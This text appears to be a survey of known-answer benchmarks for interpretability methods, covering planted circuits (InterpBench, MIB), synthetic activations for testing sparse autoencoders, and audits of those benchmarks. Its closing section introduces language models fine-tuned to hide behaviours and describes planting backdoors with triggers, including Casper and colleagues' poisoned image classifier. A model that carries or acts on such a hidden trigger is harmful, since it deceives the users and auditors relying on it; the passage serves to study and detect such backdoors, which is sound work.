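For InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues instead used the compiled network as a specification and trained a new transformer, with its own weights, to follow it. Their method builds on interchange intervention training, in which researchers pair each component of the specification with a component of the new network. They patch both components in a pair simultaneously and train the new network to respond as the specification does.

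This leaves a loophole. Suppose the specification has one component that computes 3x + 2, and the new network adds the outputs of three components, A, B and C, with A paired to the specification's component. A could compute 3x + 2 while B computes x and C computes −x. Because B and C cancel, the output is always correct and patching A always has the right effect. But patching B alone changes the output, even though B is supposed to lie outside the circuit.

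Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) closes the loophole by also patching unpaired components. For a base input b and a second input s that supplies the patch, it uses three loss terms:

- interchange loss: the difference between the specification's output and the new network's output on b, after patching a matching pair from s;
- strictness loss: the difference between the correct output for b and the new network's output after patching an unpaired component from s;
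- behaviour loss: the difference between the correct output for b and the new network's output without any patching.

The measure of difference is cross-entropy for categorical outputs and squared error for numerical ones. For the 16 main networks, the interchange and behaviour losses each had a weight of 1, and the strictness loss had a weight between 0.4 and 10. Training continued until each network passed every interchange and strictness check on separate validation data.

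InterpBench has 86 networks, 85 of which follow RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from an existing collection. The remaining network follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had proposed for GPT-2. That circuit performs indirect object identification, such as predicting "Ann" after "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave a book to". The networks are less varied than their number suggests, because at least thirty of the programs simply transform each element, for instance by doubling it or taking its cosine, and so need no communication between tokens.

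### Whether the planted circuits are really there

The planted circuits passed the checks that most resembled their training. In the 16 main networks and the indirect-object network, patching a single component outside the circuit changed at most 9 percent of outputs, and usually none. In networks trained without the strictness loss, components outside the circuit often had large effects.

Other checks gave less clear results. When the researchers set single components to zero instead of patching them, some components outside the circuit had large effects, and in one network the output changed every time. This may be partly because the strictness loss lets a component add a constant to the output, which patching preserves and zeroing removes. Many researchers consider zeroing unreliable for reasons like this, though Gupta and colleagues concede the result may also mean that the circuits are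 not entirely true.

They also replaced all the outside components at once with their average activations. If the planted circuit alone produced the output, accuracy should have stayed near 100 percent. For the 14 programs that output categories, it ranged from 63 to 100 percent. For the two that output numbers, it was 0 and 53 percent, counting answers within 0.05 as correct. As in any deletion test, unfamiliar activations may explain part of the drop. But during training they had patched unpaired components only one at a time, so two of them could also have acted as backups for each other. For the 69 networks added later, they patched a random half of the unpaired components together to discourage this.

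The labels can also wrongly include components. One program returns its input unchanged, and at least one component in its planted circuit had no measurable effect. A method that correctly left out such a component would lose points.

### How natural the weights are

To test how realistic the weights were, Gupta and colleagues compared their distribution in one layer across networks made in different ways for the same task. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence from an ordinarily trained network was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the one trained with SIIT. This shows that the SIIT network's weights are no longer mostly zero, but it is weak evidence that the network works like an ordinarily trained one, because shuffling the weights in a matrix would leave their distribution unchanged.

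In a second comparison, the researchers ran ACDC, a circuit discovery method that works backwards from the output and removes edges whose patching has little effect. They used various cut-offs and measured how accurate each network remained without the components ACDC had rejected. Over five programs, the accuracies of the SIIT networks had a correlation of 0.80 with those of ordinarily trained networks, compared with 0.57 for the compiled networks.

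ACDC also found the circuits more easily in compiled networks than in SIIT networks. It ranked edges at least as well in the compiled networks for all but five programs, which supports the objection that compiled networks are too easy a test.

SIIT addresses the complaint about zeros but not the one about superposition, because a network that performs a single small task has too few features to need superposition. SIIT also made the networks' gradients very small, possibly because the researchers trained the networks until they passed every check. This may have put methods that rely on gradients at a disadvantage.

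### Which methods found the circuits

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main networks. They published the AUROCs only as plots, but gave statistical comparisons. The third column below is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means neither tends to score higher.

| Method compared with ACDC | How it chooses edges | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
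|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | estimates all effects from one gradient | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | learns which nodes it can switch off | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | averages gradients at several points | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | learns which edges it can switch off | 0.54 | 0.03 |

ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and node-level probing. The paper concludes that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but a p-value of 0.10 from 16 networks only means that the test did not detect a difference.

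An earlier comparison had found node-level probing about as good as ACDC, but it relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand. These are a poor substitute for planted ground truth. When Gupta and colleagues examined the hand-derived circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2, they found that some components outside it had larger effects than some inside it, so a method tested against that circuit could lose points for correct answers.

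### Planted and natural circuits in one benchmark

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a planted circuit alongside results from real language models. The planted network has six layers and performs indirect object identification. The real models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark's tasks also include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science.

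Nobody knows the correct circuits in the real models, so the benchmark measures how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Let m be the amount by which a network prefers the correct answer to the answer for the counterfactual prompt. Faithfulness is then

f = (m for the circuit − m for the empty circuit) / (m for the whole model − m for the empty circuit).

To test a circuit, the researchers patch everything outside it with activations from the counterfactual prompt. If m is 4 for the whole model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the proposed circuit, faithfulness is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8, or 0.75. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the correct answer.

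Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of many sizes and summarise it in two ways. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of f against size, so it is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The circuit–model distance is the area between that curve and 1, so it is lower for circuits that behave like the whole model, and 0 is best. The table shows the distance for indirect object identification in two real models next to the AUROC on the planted circuit.

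| Method | AUROC on the planted circuit (higher is better) | Distance, GPT-2 (lower is better) | Distance, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
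| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The two kinds of score often disagree. Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than a random ranking on the planted circuit. Information flow routes, a method that uses no patching and instead compares the signals components send and receive, matched EAP-IG over inputs on the planted circuit but did hardly better than chance on Qwen.

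Surprisingly, exact patching did worse than its approximations. The researchers suggest that they may have used too few examples, since the method is slow. They also suggest that patching edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. EAP has this second limitation too, so the limitation cannot be the whole explanation.

The scores in the planted column are also uncertain because they come from one network with one circuit. A random ranking should score 0.5 on average but got 0.44, so chance alone can apparently move a score by several hundredths, and the differences among scores from 0.71 to 0.81 may mean little. The columns also use different measures and different networks, so the table cannot show whether planted circuits or faithfulness scores are misleading.

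Later work on the benchmark has mostly focused on faithfulness. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight new methods from three teams. One team averaged the edge scores of several methods, and another discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. On GPT-2, the best performance ratio on the indirect-object task rose from 2.30 to 2.43. The results table gives no planted-circuit score for any of the new methods, so it doesn't show whether they are better at finding a known circuit or only at reproducing behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports several checks for each circuit because the choice of replacement activations can reverse the ranking of methods.

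### Learning from planted circuits

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) used planted circuits as training data. They trained a graph neural network, which takes graphs as input, to predict which edges belong to a circuit. They chose its settings on 25 cases from an extended InterpBench and tested it on 16 others, where its median AUROC was 0.946. A second method, which they fitted separately to each case, reached 0.950.

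These scores are high, but the predictor may have learned to detect artifacts of planting. Strictness training makes components outside the circuit almost inert, and the predictor could rely on this difference, which may be absent from natural networks. It still scored 0.926 when the researchers prevented it from passing information between edges, so most of its success came from properties of individual edges. The researchers limit their conclusions to networks with planted circuits.

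Attempts to plant a circuit often fail. When Tan and colleagues applied SIIT to 30 more programs, only 8 of the resulting networks passed their check. A benchmark that keeps only the successes will mostly contain programs that transformers learn easily in the prescribed form.

### Planting a program in a pretrained model

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, added compiled programs to GPT-2 Large, a model already trained on ordinary text, which made their test case closer to a real language model. They used three losses: one to teach the new task, one to keep predictions on ordinary text close to the original ones, and one to ensure that a linear map could turn the model's activations at each layer into those of the compiled network. During training, they also swapped the activations outside the planted variables between examples, so that the model would rely on those variables.

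The model learned to check brackets with 99.9 percent accuracy, count the letter x with 99.2 percent and add numbers with 95.0 percent. Its predictions on unrelated text barely got worse. The model used the planted directions, since adding noise to them hurt performance much more than adding noise to random ones.

The planted models were not always accurate on inputs unlike their training data. The bracket checker was still right 98.5 percent of the time on sequences three times as long, compared with 88.6 percent for a model that had learned the task without the planted program. But accuracy fell to 2.8 percent for counting on longer sequences and to 0.9 percent for adding four-digit numbers. Some of these inputs are outside what the compiled program itself can handle, but Vergara-Browne and Soto still conclude that the model probably does not represent the same variables on inputs very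 different from its training data. A known-answer test with such a model should therefore use only inputs similar to those on which the planting worked.

The method also specifies less than SIIT does. It fixes which variables the activations contain after each layer, but not which heads compute them. Researchers could therefore use it to test interpretability methods that look for variables, but it provides no list of correct edges.

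Some evidence suggests that trained transformers contain programs like these. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small trained transformers as RASP programs, then looked for a small part of each program that could do the task alone. They often found a simple program when the transformer also worked on inputs longer than those in training. This makes planted programs more realistic for small algorithmic tasks, but a model that learns from ordinary text has to do much that RASP cannot express.

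### Whether there is only one correct circuit

Scoring a method against a planted circuit assumes that any other answer is wrong. Méloux and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail in an ordinarily trained network. One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. The total counts a circuit with a harmless extra edge as separate, so not all 85 are rival explanations.

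On average, each circuit also had 536 interpretations as a combination of logic gates. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if a researcher treats any activation above 0 as "on", and AND if only 2 counts as "on". The rest of the circuit rules out some interpretations, but usually many remain.

The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are much larger but also learn many more tasks, so these results don't show how many interpreted circuits to expect in them.

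Recent work on pretrained models also found alternative circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of Llama-2 7B in which several pathways produced the answer at the same time.

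Some alternatives may be different views of the same computation, but others are not. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in a circuit analysis and got different circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

SIIT removes many of these alternatives because it penalises any component outside the circuit that affects the output. That makes a planted circuit a fairer standard than one found in a natural network. But SIIT specifies the circuit only at the level of whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. A head's contribution can depend on where it attends, what it copies, or both, and SIIT does not specify which. Gupta and colleagues therefore count a head as found if a method finds any part of it, and they cannot use these networks to score claims about what happens inside a head.

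Possible backup circuits also complicate scoring. Geng and colleagues found that some altered circuits can score higher on faithfulness than the planted one. When a method returns an unexpected circuit, testers can check whether it reproduces the behaviour on new inputs with the rest of the network patched. If it does, the network may contain a second working circuit, and it would be unfair to count the extra edges as mistakes.

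Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it only has to predict or control behaviour. But uniqueness can matter a great deal for control, because if two circuits in a model can each produce an unwanted behaviour, an engineer who finds and disables only one will not remove the behaviour.

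## Synthetic activations with known features

To test whether a method can separate overlapping features, researchers generate activations without a network. They add up a few chosen feature directions for each simulated input, then check whether the method can recover those directions from the sums. Circuit benchmarks such as InterpBench can't test for this ability.

### Superposition

The usual formula for such activations is

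x = Σᵢ aᵢfᵢ.

Here x is the activation vector, each fᵢ is a direction of length 1, and aᵢ is the strength of feature i, which is zero for most features on any one input. In superposition there are more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and a measurement of one feature also picks up some of the others. Researchers call this interference.

The formula became standard after Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied when a network would store features this way. Their toy network, which *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) sums up in two equations, receives a list s of feature strengths, squeezes it into fewer dimensions and tries to restore it:

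h = Ws, y = max(0, Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is one feature's direction, so h is a sum of the kind above. Training adjusts W and b to bring y close to s.

The network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance, and what it stored depended on how often the features were zero. When they were usually active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and the max(0, ·) step filters out small amounts of interference.

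Larger networks have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suspected that language models also use superposition, but thought it very unclear which of their findings would generalise to real networks.

### How sparse autoencoders look for the directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) receives only the activations and has to learn the directions and their strengths. Its encoder computes

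z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc),

and its decoder rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each number in z is a latent, and the corresponding column of W_dec is the direction that the SAE has learned for it. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ,

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second discourages the SAE from using many latents at once. Most newer types replace the second term with a rule about which latents may be active.

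| Type | Which latents are active |
|---|---|
| Standard | any that the encoder makes positive |
| TopK | the k largest for each activation |
| BatchTopK | the largest across a batch of activations, k per activation on average |
| JumpReLU | those above a threshold, which training sets for each latent |
| Matryoshka | often as in BatchTopK, but the first latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own |
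| Matching Pursuit | one at a time, each time the one that best fits what is still unexplained |

Researchers who planted the features can check whether a learned direction matches a true one, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They can also check whether the latent is active when the feature is present. A latent can pass the first check and fail the second. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) examined planted features that had a learned direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, 9 percent of the matching latents never became active when the feature was present, compared with as many as 77 percent in a degraded SAE.

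### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong directions

Without planted features, researchers can measure reconstruction but not recovery, and a small example shows why reconstruction is a poor substitute. Take three features in a plane, 120° apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Each pair of features has a cosine of −0.5. Suppose an SAE has learned the four directions along the axes, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). It can rebuild any point in the plane exactly, using one horizontal and one vertical direction, but f₁ is the only feature in its dictionary. Rotating the dictionary would not help. Its directions are multiples of 90° apart and the features are 120° apart, so at most one feature can line up with a dictionary direction.

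The sparsity penalty is supposed to rule out such dictionaries. When f₂ is active alone with strength 1, the penalty is lower for the true dictionary, which needs one latent of strength 1, than for the axes, which need two, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87. But when f₂ and f₃ are both active with strength 1, their sum is (−1, 0). The true dictionary then needs two latents and the axes need only one, so the penalty is lower for the wrong dictionary. If features often occur together, an SAE can reduce its loss by learning their combinations.

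When too many features are active, even a perfect dictionary is not enough to determine their strengths from the activation alone. For example, the three directions add up to zero, so strengths of (0, 1, 1) and (0.5, 1.5, 1.5) produce the same activation.

### A test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for this gap between reconstruction and recovery on a larger scale. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features and activated about 20 at a time, independently. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so the settings matched the planted data.

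In the first version of the test, every feature was equally common, and TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any learned direction. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions.

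In the second version, the most common features were active about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 300,000, which is closer to the long-tailed pattern in language models. All four SAE types explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE gains little in reconstruction by learning the rarer features, because the most common 8 percent account for about 55 percent of all feature activity at these frequencies.

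Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data, with correlated features, could only be harder. In one respect, though, their data may be harder than real activations, because so many features share so few dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in size, so 20 active features add noise of roughly √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 to the measurement of any other feature. An active feature measures about 1, and of the nearly 3,200 inactive features, around 50 would exceed that level by chance. A linear encoder would thus detect more false features than true ones even if it had every direction right. TopK's success shows that an SAE can still learn the directions when all features are equally common, but this crowding may partly explain why the other types fail.

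### Random directions on real models

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models with part of the dictionary random, to test whether the usual scores would reveal it. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, so that training could change only the thresholds and the decoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

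The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The probe predicts a concept, such as the language of a text, from the single most informative latent. Random guessing scores 0.5. The editing test changes latents for a word such as "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan, and checks whether other facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same.

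| SAE | Variance explained | Probe accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model's descriptions of the latents were almost equally accurate, with scores of 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for the fully trained one.

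No single baseline matched the trained SAEs on every measure, so the paper's conclusion that the baselines match them is too strong. Its headline figures compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

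The soft-frozen baseline, which came closest, is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that training favours, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong alignment. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of being close enough to a given feature for training to reach it exactly, but training could still produce a useful partial match.

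The fully random decoder is a fairer test of what an SAE can do without learning directions. It still did fairly well, partly because an SAE can choose from a huge number of directions. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows this effect in numerical summaries of satellite data. An SAE that picked 16 of 1,024 random directions for each pixel explained 78 percent of the variance, while the first 16 principal components, the best fixed set, explained 70 percent. Trained SAEs did better than both.

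Random directions can reach a probe accuracy of 0.69, so an accuracy of 0.72 is much less impressive than it looks next to a guessing rate of 0.5. Heap and colleagues' experiment with randomised language models led to a similar conclusion about automatic descriptions.

TopK SAEs with random parts also scored close to fully trained ones on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setup. But if the scores barely distinguish random directions from learned ones, they can't be used to show that TopK failed to find Gemma's features either.

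### Adding correlation and hierarchy

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more structured test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. To generate an activation, a program

1. draws a random number for each feature, with correlations between features, and activates the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds;
2. switches off any feature whose parent is inactive, and leaves at most one feature active among those with the same parent;
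3. draws a strength for each remaining feature, scaled by the strength of its parent;
4. adds up the directions, multiplied by their strengths, and a small constant vector.

The second step imitates hierarchies such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". It arranges 10,880 of the features into 128 trees, in which an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. On average, 34 features are active. By the rough calculation used above, interference would almost never make an inactive feature look active, so it is much less of a problem here than in the test with 3,200 features.

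The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score directions by pairing each latent with a different true feature and averaging the cosines between the paired directions. They also treat each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature and compute F1, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present).

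Several patterns known from language models appeared in the synthetic data:

- Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents by both measures, despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor latents.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well.
- Allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision.
- Classifiers trained on labelled examples detected features better than any SAE, with an average F1 of 0.974 against about 0.88 for the best SAE.

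These matches make the benchmark more credible, but they don't show that language models store features the same way. The researchers knew the patterns beforehand, and data generated under other assumptions might reproduce them too. The benchmark's design may also partly explain Matryoshka's lead, since Matryoshka encourages general features to come before specific ones and the planted trees have that structure.

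The ranking also depends on how researchers train the SAEs. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on this benchmark, Matryoshka came last of four, with an average cosine of 0.31, and TopK came first with 0.64. They used a slightly different measure and kept the training settings from their earlier test, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adjusted Matryoshka's training to keep more of its latents in use.

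The most useful result comes from an experiment in which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the number of features fixed and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, most SAEs reconstructed the activations less well, as one would expect, but Matching Pursuit reconstructed them better while its latents got worse. Each of its steps removes as much of the remaining error as one direction can, whether or not the corresponding feature is present. When directions overlap heavily, one of them usually fits the remaining error. On a real language model, researchers would have seen only the better reconstruction, and they could not have varied the overlap to find the cause.

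Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that SAEs have problems even when features are directions. The benchmark's features are directions by construction, and the labelled classifiers show that a linear measurement can detect them, yet SAEs still make many mistakes. People often explain the failures of SAEs on language models by saying that real features may not be directions. That can't explain the mistakes in the benchmark, but on a real model both problems could contribute.

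### Testing the benchmarks themselves

Researchers usually compare SAEs on SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs trained on language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used planted features to check whether better SAEs score higher on it. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on the synthetic activations and added an oracle, whose 4,096 latents reproduce the most common planted features exactly. A good benchmark should rank the oracle first and the others roughly by how well they recover the features.

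Three of the six tests Chanin audited have a synthetic version. Sparse probing predicts a concept from a few latents. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents that matter most for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks that a classifier can still recognise the others. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained on data where all the doctors are men. It deletes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

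The table shows the rank correlation between each test's score and the recovery of planted directions across the 35 trained SAEs. A perfect test would have a correlation of 1.

| Test | With few latents | With many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 (1 latent) | 0.49 (16 latents) |
| TPP | −0.03 (10 latents) | 0.60 (500 latents) |
| SCR | 0.65 (10 latents) | −0.64 (500 latents) |

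The standard setting for TPP and SCR is to delete ten latents. At that setting, TPP scores had no relation to recovery. SCR did better, but it ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, possibly because the oracle represents a spurious feature with a single latent, so deleting ten also removes nine that carry other information. With 500 latents deleted, SCR tended to give better SAEs lower scores.

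Sparse probing was the most reliable of the three, but with 16 latents almost every SAE scored above 0.99, even though the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The scores were therefore little help in telling which of two good SAEs was better.

Chanin also found problems with the benchmarks in tests without planted features. As four SAEs were trained on Gemma-2-2B, their TPP and SCR scores with 500 latents fell. A benchmark that usually gives SAEs lower scores after more training is a poor guide to their quality. The fall in SCR agrees with the synthetic result, but the fall in TPP does not, since the synthetic TPP score rose with recovery at that setting.

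In another check on Gemma, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE, so that every latent kept its pattern of activity but received another latent's direction. The sparse probing score hardly changed (0.858 before and 0.857 after), and the score for automatic descriptions stayed at 0.790. Neither test uses the decoder, so neither can detect wrong directions. The editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An SAE with random weights and a realistic number of active latents did worse than the trained one on all six tests, which qualifies the finding that random baselines match trained SAEs. But the random SAE still scored 0.744 on sparse probing, and a reader who didn't know that random weights can score this high could mistake it for a weak but meaningful SAE.

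The audit uses one kind of synthetic data, and its results may depend on how that data is generated. When Chanin varied how often and how strongly features were active, SCR's correlation with recovery at the standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Chanin takes this as evidence that SCR is unreliable. But each variation included only five trained SAEs, and rank correlations among five items can differ this much by chance. The oracle's low rank is stronger evidence, because no reasonable measure of quality should score a flawed copy of the planted features above the features themselves.

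### Whether real activations are sparse sums

These tests all assume that each feature adds its own vector to the activation, much as each ocean cell added its own term to the output in the additive climate benchmark. The contributions don't affect one another in either case. The climate benchmark suits Integrated Gradients, which is exact on additive functions, and the synthetic activations suit SAEs, whose decoder has the same form as the formula that generates the data.

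The climate researchers trained a network on their formula and measured how closely the network fitted it. Synthetic activations, by contrast, don't come from a network, so the experiment can't show whether a network would store features this way. A method's success on them is therefore weak evidence that it works on language models. Failure is more informative, provided the synthetic data aren't harder than real activations in some way, such as crowding.

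*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from real models. Researchers have found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge direction made Claude 3 Sonnet write about the bridge. But in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie on a circle, and several models represent numbers along a spiral when adding them.

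The survey distinguishes a strong hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The circles and spirals contradict the strong version, while the weak version is so loose that hardly any finding could refute it. Synthetic benchmarks rely on a claim between the two, that sparse sums describe most of what a network stores, and a list of examples and counterexamples can't establish whether that is true.

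Results also depend on which features researchers look for. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When researchers asked instead whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99 percent. Failure to find a direction for a feature may therefore mean only that the model represents the same information using different features.

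A circle creates the same ambiguity as the three features in a plane. An SAE could represent the days of the week with seven directions, one for each day, or with the four directions along the axes. Both dictionaries would reconstruct the activations exactly, but neither would identify the position on the circle as a single quantity. A benchmark that scores latents against single directions cannot determine which dictionary is better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add such shapes to their benchmark, but they expect scoring to be difficult.

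Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the best case for the assumption in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if activations are exact sparse sums and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, the true dictionary is essentially the only efficient one. Any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some activations. The axes in the earlier example are consistent with this result because they form a larger dictionary than the true one and need two directions to describe some single features.

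The theorem doesn't show that real activations are sparse sums, so Peng and colleagues derived predictions from a related result about SAEs that are too small to hold every feature. These SAEs should learn the most common true features first, and larger SAEs should keep them. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents matched a direction in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15 percent.

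One would expect this stability if the models had a fixed stock of features, but there are other possible explanations. For example, texts have recurring topics, and even a randomised network preserves some of that structure. Stability also varies between settings. Chanin cites an earlier study in which SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights shared about 30 percent of their features.

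Even where sparse sums describe real activations well, the activations have other properties that a generator may leave out. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) studies one of these, which is that in some networks a few dimensions have large values that hardly change between inputs. Identical SAEs had almost no dead latents (latents that never become active) on GPT-2, but 72 percent of latents were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure.

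They measured the constant part by γ, the length of the average activation divided by the overall size of the variation around it. If a latent's initial weights point away from a large average, no input can activate it. For 100,000 inputs, the predicted share of latents that are dead from the start for this reason is

Φ(−4.26/γ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is close to zero for γ = 1 and about 39 percent for γ = 15, roughly AlphaFold3's value. A second formula covers latents that could become active but always lose to stronger ones in a TopK SAE.

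Simon and colleagues first confirmed the effect on synthetic activations, where they could vary γ alone. Across 454 combinations of real models and layers, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of dead latents of the first kind and 0.89 with the share of the second kind. On AlphaFold3, subtracting the average activation before training cut the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 98 percent to under 5 percent. SynthSAEBench adds only a small constant to its activations, so an SAE that does well on it could still fail on a network like AlphaFold3 unless its users subtract the average first.

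## Language models trained to hide a known behaviour

Synthetic activations have known features, but no network produces them. To test methods on a full-sized language model, researchers can plant a behaviour by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples). They can then check whether an auditor who starts without hints finds the behaviour.

### Backdoors

The simplest behaviour to plant is a backdoor, or trojan, which makes a model respond in a chosen way whenever its input contains a trigger. Backdoors are a security problem because an attacker could plant one in a model that other people download. They are also convenient for known-answer tests because whoever plants one chooses both the trigger and the response.

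In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used backdoors to test interpretability tools on an image classifier. They planted twelve backdoors, altering about one training image in 3,000 or 1,500 for each. Four were triggered by a small patch such as a smiley face, four by a visual style such as wood grain, and four by an ordinary object. One of the object backdoors made the network label some pictures of forks as cicadas.

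Casper and colleagues first gave 16 attribution methods pictures that contained a patch. Most struggled to locate the patch better than an edge detector would. Nine other methods generated images meant to show what drives the network towards a class. The researchers showed these images to 1,000 people, who had to pick each trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time, and no single method raised people's accuracy above 50 percent. None worked for the style triggers. The researchers point out that a planted backdoor tends to be a very strong association, so real faults may be harder to find. The object triggers, though, worked on only 31 to 43 percent of test images, so a tool that missed one had a weaker association to find.

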